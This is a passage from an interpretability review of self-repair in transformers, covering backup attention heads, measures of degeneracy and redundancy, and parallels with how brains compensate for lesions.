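The three smaller models did slightly better after the damage than before it, but the two largest recovered only about a third of the loss. Zero ablation can inflate self-repair through the final normalization, but this contributed at most 0.12 logits here. A separate comparison at a loss of 0.5 logits gave a similar result, in which the smallest model recovered slightly more than it lost and the largest recovered about a quarter.

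Most of the decline occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and there is only one trained model of each size. The reported uncertainty covers variation between prompts but not between training runs, so the pattern may partly reflect chance differences between runs.

Heads in the larger models still reacted, even though net repair was low. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the changes in all the remaining heads, excluding those that suppress the correct name, added up to only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held the 34 most responsive heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. They suggest that helpful and harmful reactions may partly cancel when many heads respond, though they haven't tested this. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head was enough to cover 90% of the positive response.

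They also found compensation in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's OPT models. In one test they left the retrieval heads running but rounded their weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in OPT, so the largest models compensated less than the smallest. When they instead removed a random half of a Pythia model's heads, sparing those that suppress the correct name, average repair was close to zero. Removing that many heads presumably removes many of the components that would otherwise have compensated.

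The 32% for Pythia-6.9B isn't directly comparable to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of about the same size, because the two studies measured different things. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tracked a single token's logit. The name task uses the difference between two names' logits, so an MLP layer that lowers both equally doesn't affect the result. If that layer lowers them less after an ablation, the change would count as compensation in McGrath and colleagues' study but not in the name task.

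Further training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) used the formula from Rushing and Nanda to measure self-repair for name mover 9.9 during fine-tuning on the name task. Self-repair grew steadily at first and then shifted abruptly. The paper tentatively attributes this to dropout and a growing number of backup heads, and describes the work as an initial investigation. If fine-tuning also made the head itself contribute more, self-repair could have grown in logits without covering a larger share of the loss.

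Ahmad and colleagues studied instruction-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, they weakened the signal in one or two neurons that carry more than half of the model's true-or-false judgment. They then examined 81 later units, mostly neurons and parts of heads. Of these, 52 shifted in a way that offset the loss, 16 shifted in a way that added to it, and 13 showed no reliable response. The 52-to-16 ratio isn't an estimate for whole models, because the researchers had selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

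Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied whole layers in seven model families without removing any. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), layers tend to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. The reversal grows and shrinks with the earlier layer's contribution, so removing that layer should also remove much of the reversal, which researchers testing for self-repair could count as compensation. Patrawala and colleagues didn't measure how much of a logit the loss of this reversal would restore. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model in which researchers discovered backup heads, so GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to damage.

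## Degeneracy, redundancy and which of them backup heads show

Biologists call parts redundant when they can cover for each other because they are alike, and degenerate when they differ but can still do the same job. Backup heads could fit either description. If they are spare copies of the name mover heads, GPT-2 small is redundant. If they are heads with other work that can also copy names, the compensation looks more like the degeneracy neuroscientists describe in brains.

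### What the terms mean

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, define degeneracy as "the ability of elements that are structurally different to perform the same function", whereas redundancy requires identical elements. They add that structurally different elements may produce different outputs in other contexts. A 2001 review by Edelman and Joseph Gally collects examples of degeneracy from every scale of biology. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, builds on that review and makes dependence on context part of the definition, so degenerate parts must be interchangeable under some conditions and do different things under others.

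The standard example is the genetic code. Cells read a gene in triplets of letters called codons, and most of the twenty amino acids have more than one codon, so a gene's letters can change without changing the protein. But codons for the same amino acid are not equivalent under all conditions. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) cites work on bacteria in which environmental stress exposed differences between such codons and changed how much protein the cells made.

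Whitacre gives two examples that are closer to backup heads. The adhesin genes in yeast usually have separate roles in development, but they can perform each other's functions when their activity levels change. Cells can break down glucose by two chemical pathways that can substitute for each other even though their overall effects differ. In both examples, each gene or pathway has its own function even when the others are intact.

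Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, separate degeneracy from several neighboring ideas. The table adds made-up examples with attention heads.

| Term | Meaning | Example with heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional plasticity | One part does different jobs in different contexts | A head copies names in some texts and closes quotation marks in others |
| Pure redundancy | Two parts have identical functions in every context | Two heads always copy the same names equally strongly |
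| Functional redundancy | Two parts have the same single function but become active in different contexts | Two heads can only copy names, and one does so mainly when the other doesn't |
| Degeneracy | Two parts have several functions each, alike in some contexts and different in others | Two heads both copy names in some texts, but only one of them closes quotation marks in others |

Functional redundancy is the hardest of these to tell apart from degeneracy in a transformer. A head that becomes active only after an ablation may seem to have changed its function when it has only one function and rarely performs it. Researchers also use the terms differently. Kocaoglu and Alexander list "functional redundancy" as another name for degeneracy, and *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) notes that some researchers use redundancy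 and degeneracy interchangeably. So an interpretability paper that calls a set of heads redundant may not be claiming that they are copies.

The distinction matters because identical parts fail under the same conditions, while parts that differ usually have different weaknesses. Whitacre and Bender simulated proteins that could each bind two kinds of target molecule. Any two proteins shared both targets or neither in the redundant version, and at most one in the degenerate version. Both versions had the same combined capabilities, but the degenerate one coped better with changes in the environment, and its advantage grew with the size of the changes.

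They explain this by chains of substitution. Suppose too few parts are doing job Z, too many are doing job X, and no part can do both. A part that can do X and Y can move to Y, which frees a part that can do Y and Z to move to Z. In a system of pure copies, the surplus at X couldn't relieve the shortage at Z. The simulations are abstract, so they don't show that brains or language models work this way. They do suggest checking whether a backup head that starts moving names does less of some other job.

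### One rhythm from different circuits

Neuroscientists often illustrate degeneracy with Eve Marder's research on the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve activity that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. A small group of pacemaker neurons drives the rhythm, and two types of follower neurons fire after them in a fixed order. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) describes two computer models of this circuit from Marder's group. The models differ greatly in the strengths of their synapses and in how easily various ions cross the neurons' membranes, yet they produce very similar rhythms. Recordings from animals also show the same rhythm despite differences in their circuits.

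Bernard uses the two models to explain why the same treatment can have different effects on different brains. A drug that blocks one type of ion channel might weaken the rhythm in an animal that relies on that channel, and do nothing in an animal whose other properties make the channel unimportant. The average effect would describe neither animal well. The same caution applies to ablating a head, because the effect depends on what the rest of the model can do.

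Unlike the work on backup heads, the pyloric example compares whole circuits in different animals, and two circuits that produce the same rhythm may not be able to take over from each other. The closest parallel is a pair of separately trained models that complete the name sentences equally well with different weights. There is also a partial parallel within GPT-2 small. The knockout changes which heads do most of the copying, but the model probably still follows the same three steps, in which case two different circuits carry out the same mechanism.

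In machine learning, "degeneracy" also has a mathematical meaning: many settings of a model's weights give the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same output for every input, as does any other pair whose product is 6. Likewise, an attention head's OV matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, so doubling every entry in one and halving every entry in the other leaves the head's behavior unchanged.

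A model can have many equally good weight settings and still be unable to compensate for damage. In the tiny model, setting either weight to zero reduces the output to zero. A trained model with backup heads, however, can still do the task after other heads are removed, with its remaining weights unchanged.

### Measuring degeneracy and redundancy

Tononi and colleagues proposed measures of degeneracy and redundancy, both based on mutual information. The mutual information between two quantities is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. Mutual information alone doesn't show which quantity influences the other, so the experimenter adds random variation to some units of a network and measures the resulting mutual information between those units and the output.

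Let $X$ be a system of $n$ units, $O$ its output, and $MI^P$ the mutual information under such a perturbation. As Albert and colleagues restate it, redundancy is

$$R(X;O) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

The redundancy measure adds up the information each unit carries about the output when the experimenter perturbs it alone, then subtracts the information all the units carry together. When units have the same effect, the sum counts the same information several times, so redundancy is high.

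Kocaoglu and Alexander give the formula for degeneracy as

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[ \left\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O) \right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O) \right]$$

where $X_j^k$ is a subset of $k$ units and the angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of that size. If every unit made its own separate contribution, half the units would on average carry half the information. Degeneracy adds up how far subsets of each size exceed that proportional share. In other words, it measures how much more information the parts share with the output than they would if they were independent, as *Entropy, mutual information, and systematic measures of structured spiking neural networks* (2019) explains.

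Two simplified systems show how to calculate degeneracy and redundancy. Each has two units, A and B, which can be on or off and connect directly to the output. In the first system, the output is on if at least one unit is on (A OR B). In the second, the output shows the state of each unit separately. In each system, the experimenter switches one unit on and off at random while the other stays off, then switches both at random.

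| Information about the output, in bits | A OR B | Both reported separately |
|---|---|---|
| Only A varies | 1 | 1 |
| Only B varies | 1 | 1 |
| Both vary | 0.81 | 2 |
| Redundancy | 1.19 | 0 |
| Degeneracy | 0.59 | 0 |

When only one unit varies, the OR output follows it, so each unit alone carries one bit. When both vary, the output is on in three cases out of four, which makes it easier to guess, so the two units together carry only 0.81 bits. Redundancy is 1 + 1 − 0.81 = 1.19. Degeneracy is 1 − 0.81/2 = 0.59, since the term for both units together is always zero. When the output shows each unit's state separately, each unit carries half of the total, so both measures are zero.

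Albert and colleagues also give a version of the degeneracy formula that compares each subset with the rest of the system. It gives the same 0.59 if we average over subsets of the same size, as their text describes. Their printed formula has a sum where the average should be, which would double the result here.

The OR example cannot separate degeneracy from redundancy, because with two units degeneracy always equals half of redundancy. A made-up system with six units can separate them. Each unit that is on flips one or more bits of the output, and the experimenter again varies some units at random and keeps the rest off.

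| How the six units affect the output | Average bits carried by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flips its own bit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All six flip the same bit | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| There are three bits; three units flip one each, and the other three each flip a different pair | 1, 2, 2.8, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4.3 |

In the last system, no two units have the same effect, but several combinations of units can control each bit. This system has less redundancy and more degeneracy than the system of copies. Tononi and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated neural networks. Degeneracy was low when every unit affected the output independently, and when many units had similar effects but no independent ones. It was high when units had both overlapping and independent effects.

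Neither formula accounts for how the units are built, so two differently built units get the same score as two copies if their effects are the same. The formulas therefore measure whether parts can have different effects, which is easier to test than whether they differ in structure but doesn't quite match the original definition.

### Disagreements about what degeneracy requires

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, propose very different definitions. They treat the brain as a system that infers the hidden causes of what it senses. If $P(s)$ is its belief about the causes before an observation and $Q(s)$ its belief afterward, degeneracy is the entropy of $Q$, or how uncertain the brain still is. Redundancy is how far the belief had to move. The two are related by

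$$\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)]}_{\text{redundancy}} = \underbrace{E_Q[-\log P(s)]}_{\text{cost}} - \underbrace{E_Q[-\log Q(s)]}_{\text{degeneracy}}$$

Their example is lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. If both hands are equally likely beforehand, the cost is 1 bit whatever happens. Someone who learns only that the cup went up still considers both hands equally likely, so degeneracy is 1 bit and redundancy is zero. Someone who sees the right hand lift it knows which hand was used, so degeneracy is zero and redundancy is 1 bit.

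These definitions are hard to apply to attention heads. A researcher would first have to specify which hidden causes the language model assigns probabilities to, and then find those probabilities. Next-token probabilities are not enough, because they are for what comes next, not for which component or cause produced it. Sajid and colleagues also hold that degeneracy and redundancy cannot be localized to one representation or neural system, so their account cannot be used to decide whether a particular head is a degenerate partner of another.

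In the informal version of their distinction, which is more useful here, being able to lift the cup with either hand is degenerate, and using both hands when one would do is redundant. In the intact model, all three name movers copy "Mary" at the same time, which resembles using both hands. But each additional head raises the logit further and makes the model more confident, whereas a second hand adds nothing if one can already lift the cup.

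Sajid and colleagues also connect degeneracy to lesions whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues found such an effect when they removed the name movers and the backup heads together. This is good evidence that the two groups overlap in what they can do, but it doesn't favor degeneracy over redundancy, because removing two identical copies would have the same kind of effect.

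*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) sets a condition that could distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. To count as degenerate, different ways of producing the same output must also diverge in contexts other than those for which they were selected. Otherwise, they would be indistinguishable from copies. For example, two ways of reaching for a cup might ordinarily bring the hand to the same place but differ when the arm meets an obstacle.

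The paper also argues that the result depends on the choice of output and how finely one describes the system. Two heads may have the same effect on which name the model prefers but different effects on thousands of other tokens. They may also have different weights but fit the same description, "attends to a name and copies it". In any test of backup heads, researchers can therefore make the heads look more redundant by choosing a narrow output and a coarse description, or more degenerate by doing the opposite.

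### Do backup heads differ in structure from name movers?

All heads in GPT-2 small have the same design and size but differ in their weights and layer. Defining structure as design alone would rule out degeneracy between any two heads, which seems too strict because neuroscientists would not apply that standard to brains. Bernard suggests that two neighboring cortical cells of the same type could look alike and do the same job with different sets of ion channels, and counts this as degeneracy. Weights are a reasonable counterpart to ion channels, since both determine how a component responds to its input.

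If structure instead means weights, almost every pair of heads counts as structurally different. Training starts the heads from different random values, so even two heads that do the same thing will have different weights. The useful question is whether these differences lead to different behavior.

A head's layer also matters, because it determines what the head can read. Suppose someone copied the weights of name mover 9.9 into a head in layer 10. The copy would read a residual stream to which 9.6 and 9.9 had already added "Mary", and it might respond more weakly for that reason alone. If those two heads were then ablated, it might respond more strongly, so even an exact copy could behave like a backup. This fits Rushing and Nanda's finding that backup heads start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

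A head's layer cannot be the whole explanation, though. Name mover 10.0 is in the same layer as backup heads 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10, so all five read the same input. Only 10.0 contributes strongly in the intact model, so its weights must differ from the others' in a way that matters for this task. Likewise, 9.0 reads the same input as 9.6 and 9.9 but contributes less. These heads are therefore not exact copies, but if they differ only in strength, they are still closer to copies than to specialists in something else.

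### Do they do the same job, and do they have others?

The knockout experiments show that backup heads do the same job as the name movers under some conditions. Whether two heads do the same job depends on which output is measured. If it is the logit of "Mary", a head has to copy "Mary" to raise it, but if it is the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", a head can also help by lowering the logit of "John".

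The effect of head 9.7 on the logit of "John" is unclear. If the head lowers that logit, it would be a good example of degeneracy for the preference between the two names, because it would favor "Mary" by a different method from the name movers. It would not be an example for the logit of "Mary" alone, because it would contribute nothing to that logit.

The condition that the heads must also do different jobs is the hardest to test. The best available evidence comes from methods that infer a head's functions from its weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* treats the OV matrix as a table, with a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each token whose logit it might change. A relation such as "copy this name" or "go from a country to its capital" corresponds to certain cells in that table. A head counts as implementing a relation if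 enough of those cells have high values.

An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on a particular set of sentences. The many relations it found in each name mover amount to functional plasticity, at least in what the heads are able to do. Degeneracy also requires a backup head to have a different set of additional relations from the name mover it covers for. Two heads with the same relations would still be redundant, however many they had, so comparing the relations of the name movers and the backup heads would be a fairly direct test.

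Even that test would be incomplete, because the table leaves out the QK matrix and so gives little information about when a head uses a relation. Two heads could implement the same relations but attend to different words, which would make them active in different texts. Under Whitacre and Bender's definitions, this could be functional redundancy if the heads have only one function, or degeneracy if they have several and use different ones in the same context.

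It is similarly hard to tell whether a head used in several tasks has several functions. Induction heads help the model continue repeated sequences, but on the name task they contribute information about the repeated name. They could be described as having two functions, because the model uses their output for different purposes, or just one, which is to look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Likewise, a name mover that is also active in a sentence about who phoned whom has not necessarily acquired a new function. Showing that a head takes part in several tasks is therefore weaker evidence for degeneracy than showing that its effects differ from its partner's.

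Heads 10.2, 11.2 and 11.9 don't simply copy "Mary" in the intact model, which is some evidence of different behavior on the name sentences themselves. But 11.2 and 11.9 read the name movers' output, among other things, and 10.2 reads the output of 9.6 and 9.9. These heads may do something different only because the name movers have already written "Mary" to the stream. In that case, their behavior is a by-product of being later in the model, not a separate job useful for something else.

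The backup heads also seem to depend on the same earlier heads as the name movers. Reversing the information from the S-inhibition heads made the model prefer "John" nearly as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". If the backup heads had an independent way to find the right name, they might have offset some of this effect, but they evidently offset very little. This evidence is only suggestive, because the name movers were still active in that test and may have kept the backup heads suppressed.

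### Near-copies and possible cases of degeneracy

The same description doesn't fit all eight backup heads, so the table gives the most plausible one for each, based on that head's behavior on the name sentences.

| Backup heads | Behavior in the intact model | Most plausible description |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Copies "Mary" weakly, in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 | Redundant; a weaker name mover that cannot react to the others' loss |
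| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Copy "Mary" weakly | Near-copies that respond more when other heads contribute less |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Copy both names | Possibly degenerate |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and mostly raises its logit | The strongest candidate for degeneracy |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John", with an unclear effect | Undetermined |

Four of the eight heads therefore look like near-copies of the name movers, which agrees with Rushing and Nanda's view of the two groups. Even these four could be degenerate if they behave differently from the name movers on other texts, but nothing in their behavior on this task suggests that they do.

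Head 11.2 is the strongest candidate for degeneracy because its usual effect on this task is the opposite of a name mover's. Its place on the list suggests that it makes the correct name more likely after the knockout. If so, it has the same function as the name movers in one condition and a different function in another. But making "John" more likely may not be a function, since the head could just be doing the task badly when it copies the wrong name.

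Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads for their effect on these sentences after this knockout, so the 2026 condition requires a difference in some other context. Rushing and Nanda looked at more general text and found that the backup heads sometimes move names there too, which is evidence of the same function in a new context. Showing degeneracy would require finding texts on which a backup head and a name mover both have substantial but different effects.

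Kocaoglu and Alexander have a stricter requirement, which seems too strong. They write that degeneracy involves components changing roles, with one taking over a new function after damage. Codons for the same amino acid are the standard example of degeneracy, and they don't switch roles. Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the heads they could test respond linearly. This counts against backup heads meeting the requirement, since a head with a fixed response doesn't take on a new role when the name movers are removed. But such a head can still have different effects in different contexts, because its inputs differ.

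Much of the remaining compensation is neither redundancy nor degeneracy, because no other component takes over the name movers' function of copying names. The negative heads compensate by lowering the logit of "Mary" by less, and the final normalization can make up for part of a loss by rescaling what is left. Self-repair scores include these passive effects, so a large score is not evidence that a model has much degeneracy.

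### Could anyone compute the measures for heads?

The main studies of backup heads report changes in logits and direct effects, not the measures that Tononi and colleagues proposed. It is unclear whether anyone has computed those measures for attention heads. Computing them by brute force for a whole model would be impossible, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Kocaoglu and Alexander used networks of only 10 units and concluded that the standard method is infeasible even for moderately sized networks. With 100 on-off units, a simulation would need about $10^{30}$ steps to visit every state once.

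A smaller version would be practical, because the three name movers and eight backup heads have only 2,048 combinations of intact and ablated heads. A researcher could run GPT-2 small with each combination on many name sentences, and treat each head as a unit that is either on or off, as in the examples above. The output could be the difference between the two names' logits, sorted into a few ranges.

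This would probably confirm that the heads overlap, but a single output like this leaves little room for them to have independent effects. The researcher would need to repeat the calculation with a richer output, such as the logits of many tokens on varied texts. Heads that still overlap on the richer output would be redundant, and heads that overlap only on the name task would be degenerate. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* similarly proposes using the gap between two definitions of the output to estimate how redundant and how degenerate a system is.

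The scores would still need careful interpretation. In one set of simulations, Kocaoglu and Alexander found that cutting connections increased the measured degeneracy when it should have reduced it. Units that had lost their connections had constant outputs, which the formula treats like outputs that stay stable despite damage. The problem disappeared when they made all units vary at random. They also found that individual networks could have negative scores for some subset sizes, and the biological meaning of these scores is unclear.

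Another limitation, which Albert and colleagues point out, is that the redundancy measure gives one number for the whole system and doesn't identify the redundant parts. Gong and colleagues' ranking is more useful for finding which heads respond to a given knockout. The information measures could add an estimate of how far the heads in a group are copies of each other, which neither that ranking nor a self-repair score provides.

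## Compensation and recovery in brains

Brains also compensate for damage, but "recovery" covers at least three processes. Intact circuits may take over at once, using connections they already have. Areas far from the damage may work badly for a while because they have lost their usual input, and then return to normal. The brain may also reorganize slowly, as nerve cells form new connections and the person relearns the ability through practice. A stroke patient whose weak hand improves over several months may benefit from all three, and watching the hand isn't enough to determine which ones contributed.

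Damage to one brain area can temporarily disturb distant areas, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. When the disturbance ends, an ability can return even though no other area has taken over the damaged area's work. Experiments that control how long a disruption lasts and whether the subject can practice afterward can separate this kind of recovery from one in which another area takes over.

### A takeover within minutes

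The dorsal premotor cortex, in the upper part of the frontal lobe, helps people choose between possible movements, and its left side is dominant. In *Functionally-specific reorganisation in human dorsal premotor cortex* (2007), O'Shea, Johansen-Berg and colleagues disrupted the left side in eleven volunteers with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull. They applied one pulse per second for 15 minutes. In a brain scanner, the volunteers alternated between a task that required choosing the right response to a signal and a simpler task that required no choice. Each volunteer did this twice, once after the stimulation and once without it.

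The stimulation made the motor cortex less excitable but didn't affect performance on either task in the scanner. Activity increased in the right premotor cortex and in connected areas near the midline of the brain, but only when the volunteers had to choose a response. Stimulating the left sensorimotor cortex did not produce the same pattern. The increase therefore depended on both the task and the disrupted area, much as the backup heads responded only to the loss of the name movers.

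Increased activity alone doesn't show that the right side was helping. According to Medical Xpress' *The brain can rapidly reorganise to recover from damage* (2007), the researchers also disrupted one of the newly active areas, the right premotor cortex, and performance worsened again. Gong and colleagues used the same reasoning with GPT-2 small, which did worse when they prevented the backup heads from responding. In both cases, the drop in performance showed that the blocked response had been helping.

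The choice task activated both the left and right premotor cortex even without the disruptive stimulation. The backup heads are similar in this way too, since several already copied the correct name weakly in the intact model.

The timing is less similar. Medical Xpress reported that the volunteers were slower at first and needed about four minutes to return to normal. The scanner results show no slowing, perhaps because it had passed by the time the measurements were taken. Kornysheva and Schubotz (2011) also found an early deficit in *Impairment of Auditory-Motor Timing and Compensatory Reorganization after Ventral Premotor Cortex Stimulation*. They stimulated a lower part of the left premotor cortex in 16 volunteers, who then tapped their fingers in time with a rhythm. The tapping was less accurate in the first part of the test after stimulation.

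The compensation took four minutes, which is too fast for new nerve fibers to grow. But signals cross the brain in a fraction of a second, so rerouting activity through existing connections shouldn't take that long. Some connections may have become stronger or weaker in that time.

### Restoring a plan in mice

A much faster example comes from mice that had to remember which way to lick. The mouse feels an object with its whiskers, and the object's position determines whether licking left or right earns a reward. The mouse must then wait for a signal before licking. During this delay, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area, fire at different rates depending on which way the mouse is about to lick. Researchers call this difference selectivity and use it to follow the mouse's plan over time.

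Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence the premotor cortex of mice for about half a second early in the delay before a movement. The activity that encoded the plan returned quickly after they silenced one side of the brain, but not after they silenced both. A third area able to restore the plan by itself should have done so in both cases, so the information must have come from the other hemisphere. In other mice, they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers between the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain a plan by itself.

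Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, measured how complete the rescue is. They used a 1.7-second delay and again silenced one side for part of it. Across 79 sessions with 27 mice, selectivity had recovered to an average of 2.24 spikes per second by the end of the delay, about 78% of the 2.87 measured without silencing. The mice licked in the correct direction 77.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% normally.

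Individual mice varied widely around these averages. Chen and colleagues recorded from both hemispheres at once and calculated how much selectivity one hemisphere kept while the other was silenced. In some mice, each hemisphere kept most of its selectivity, and the silenced side recovered well afterward. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also abolished selectivity in the right, and then neither side recovered.

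Both hemispheres had contained the same information about the choice beforehand, but the copy in the right hemisphere was of little use in these other mice because it depended on the left. Copies protect against damage only if one can survive the loss of the other. This also applies to backup heads, which can work without the name movers but seem to need the same earlier heads as the name movers do.

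Training shaped the dependence between hemispheres. In the standard task, the object touched the whiskers on the right side of the face, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the object on the left, the asymmetry shifted toward the right hemisphere. Brains with similar anatomy can therefore respond very differently to the same disruption because of what the animals have learned.

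The hemispheres must communicate for one to help the other recover from a disruption, but a hemisphere that always followed the other would lose its own plan when the other was disrupted. Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the connection depends on the current state of activity, so the intact hemisphere can ignore corrupt input and still help the other recover.

### A skill that survives permanent damage but not brief silencing

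In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that permanent damage to a brain area did less harm than temporarily silencing it in rats and songbirds.

Earlier research had shown that rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water could still do this five to ten days after losing the motor cortex that controls the paw. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into this area in five rats trained on the same task. Performance dropped sharply, even though the drug affected a much smaller volume than the permanent damage had. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterward it pressed the lever as well as before.

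In zebra finches, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, an area thought to generate the timing of the bird's song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days after the injury. When researchers silenced Nif in five other birds with the drug muscimol, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injections slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the babbling was probably not caused by the drug spreading to HVC.

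To see what happens in the first hours after damage, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In 4 of 11 birds, they destroyed more than 80% of it. HVC immediately became much less active. The birds began to sing again after an average of 1.3 hours, and some early songs were badly degraded. HVC's activity during silence recovered over the following hours, and its activity during singing recovered over a few days. The songs were back to normal by the second day.

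HVC could therefore produce the song without Nif, but the sudden loss of Nif's input disrupted it. This is a case of diaschisis, and recovery did not require another area to learn Nif's function. Practice doesn't explain the recovery either, because the rats had not trained between the damage and the test, and the birds with damage on both sides had not sung in the meantime. Each animal still regained its skill in its original, individual form.

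Otchy and colleagues think homeostasis is the most likely explanation for the recovery. Neurons that are less active than usual become easier to excite until their activity returns to normal. In a computer simulation of HVC as a chain of neurons, removing the input from Nif made activity travel along the chain more slowly and often stop early. Letting each neuron adjust its threshold corrected both problems. After the damage, the birds sang more slowly and broke off more songs, as the simulation predicted, but other mechanisms could have contributed to their recovery.

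Zero ablation can cause a similar problem by removing the constant part of a head's output, much as muscimol removes the excitation that HVC normally receives. But a model with frozen weights has no homeostasis. If later components work badly without that constant input, they will not recover as the model processes more text, so the ablated model stays in the condition the birds were in during the first hours.

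### Slow reorganization

Besides redistributing activity, the brain can grow new nerve branches and strengthen or weaken connections over weeks and months, and people can learn to reach the same goal with different movements. Otchy and colleagues write that recovery after brain damage is usually explained by people learning new strategies and the brain repurposing undamaged circuits. Both depend on renewed experience with the task.

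*Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* gives an example where new connections matter. After a stroke, some rats were trained in grasping and treated against Nogo, a protein that limits the growth of nerve fibers. Their grasping improved, and fibers from the undamaged motor cortex grew to the side of the body that the stroke had weakened. When the researchers used light to silence the neurons with these rerouted fibers, the recovered grasping became significantly worse. The same light did not affect grasping in rats that had surgery but no stroke.

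The design is similar to O'Shea and colleagues' second disruption, and it again shows that the new activity supports performance. But here the connections themselves had changed. Nobody could have predicted the full extent of this recovery by testing the rats immediately after the stroke, because the pathway that later supported grasping was not yet in place.

Changes in activity after damage are not always helpful. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* studied monkeys after an injury to the motor cortex. Activity in the premotor cortex on the injured side decreased, more so when the monkeys moved the unaffected arm than when they moved the weakened one. Muscle activity in the unaffected arm had not changed, so weaker movement does not explain all of the reorganization. In transformers, later heads' responses to an ablation can likewise help or harm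 the model.

### Why patients keep abilities after losing active areas

Some patients never seem to lose the ability to do a task, even after losing a brain area that scans show is active when healthy people do it. The neuroscientists Cathy Price, Karl Friston and Uta Noppeney have used degeneracy to explain such cases. If more than one set of areas can support the task, an area can be active in healthy people without being necessary. In Sajid and colleagues' cup example, someone who injures one hand can still lift the cup with the other.

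Frisch's *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* (2014) reviews evidence of compensation in the language abilities of people with slow-growing brain tumors. These tumors can reach several centimeters and still be discovered because of a seizure rather than because the patient has trouble speaking or thinking. Brain scans show that, during language tasks, these patients use areas that are not normally active, such as Brodmann area 46 in the frontal lobe. Patients may also keep their abilities after the tumor is removed.

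The tumor's gradual growth probably matters. Frisch notes that the brain also compensates after a stroke, which destroys tissue suddenly, but that compensation can be especially striking when damage develops slowly. The language example may therefore involve slow reorganization as well as immediate compensation. Degeneracy is compatible with either, since it concerns which structures can do a job, not how quickly they can start.

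A patient may also keep an ability after brain damage because they never used the damaged area for it. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, describe how Noppeney and colleagues distinguished degeneracy within one person, who may have several mechanisms for the same task, from degeneracy between people, who may use different mechanisms. Suppose that some people remember a list of objects by picturing them and others by silently repeating their names. Damage to an area needed for mental images would impair only those who rely on pictures. The others would appear to have compensated, although no other part of their brains had taken over the damaged area's role.

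This is difficult to rule out in a patient, because doctors rarely have detailed recordings from before the injury. A researcher studying a language model can run the same text through the intact and damaged versions and see which heads changed.

### Point-by-point comparison with a language model

The table compares an ablated language model with the three processes in brains.

| | Ablated model with frozen weights | Immediate compensation | Lifting of diaschisis | Slow reorganization |
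|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time course | A single pass through the layers | Under two seconds in mice; about four minutes in O'Shea and colleagues' volunteers | Hours to days in finches | Usually weeks or months |
| Connections | Fixed | Mostly existing ones, though their strength may change | Existing ones, while neurons become easier to excite | New or altered |
| Paths of influence | From earlier to later components only | Both directions | Both directions | Both directions |
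| What sets it off | Different input to later components | Different input from the disrupted area | Probably activity below a neuron's usual level | Changed activity and failure at the task |
| How complete it is | From none to more than the loss | About 78% of selectivity in mice; normal performance in people | Normal song | Varies, and often incomplete |

How fast damage occurs can change the outcome in a brain, as the comparison of tumors with strokes suggests, but it makes no difference in a frozen model. Ablating three heads one by one over a month has the same effect as ablating them all at once, because nothing carries over from one run to the next.

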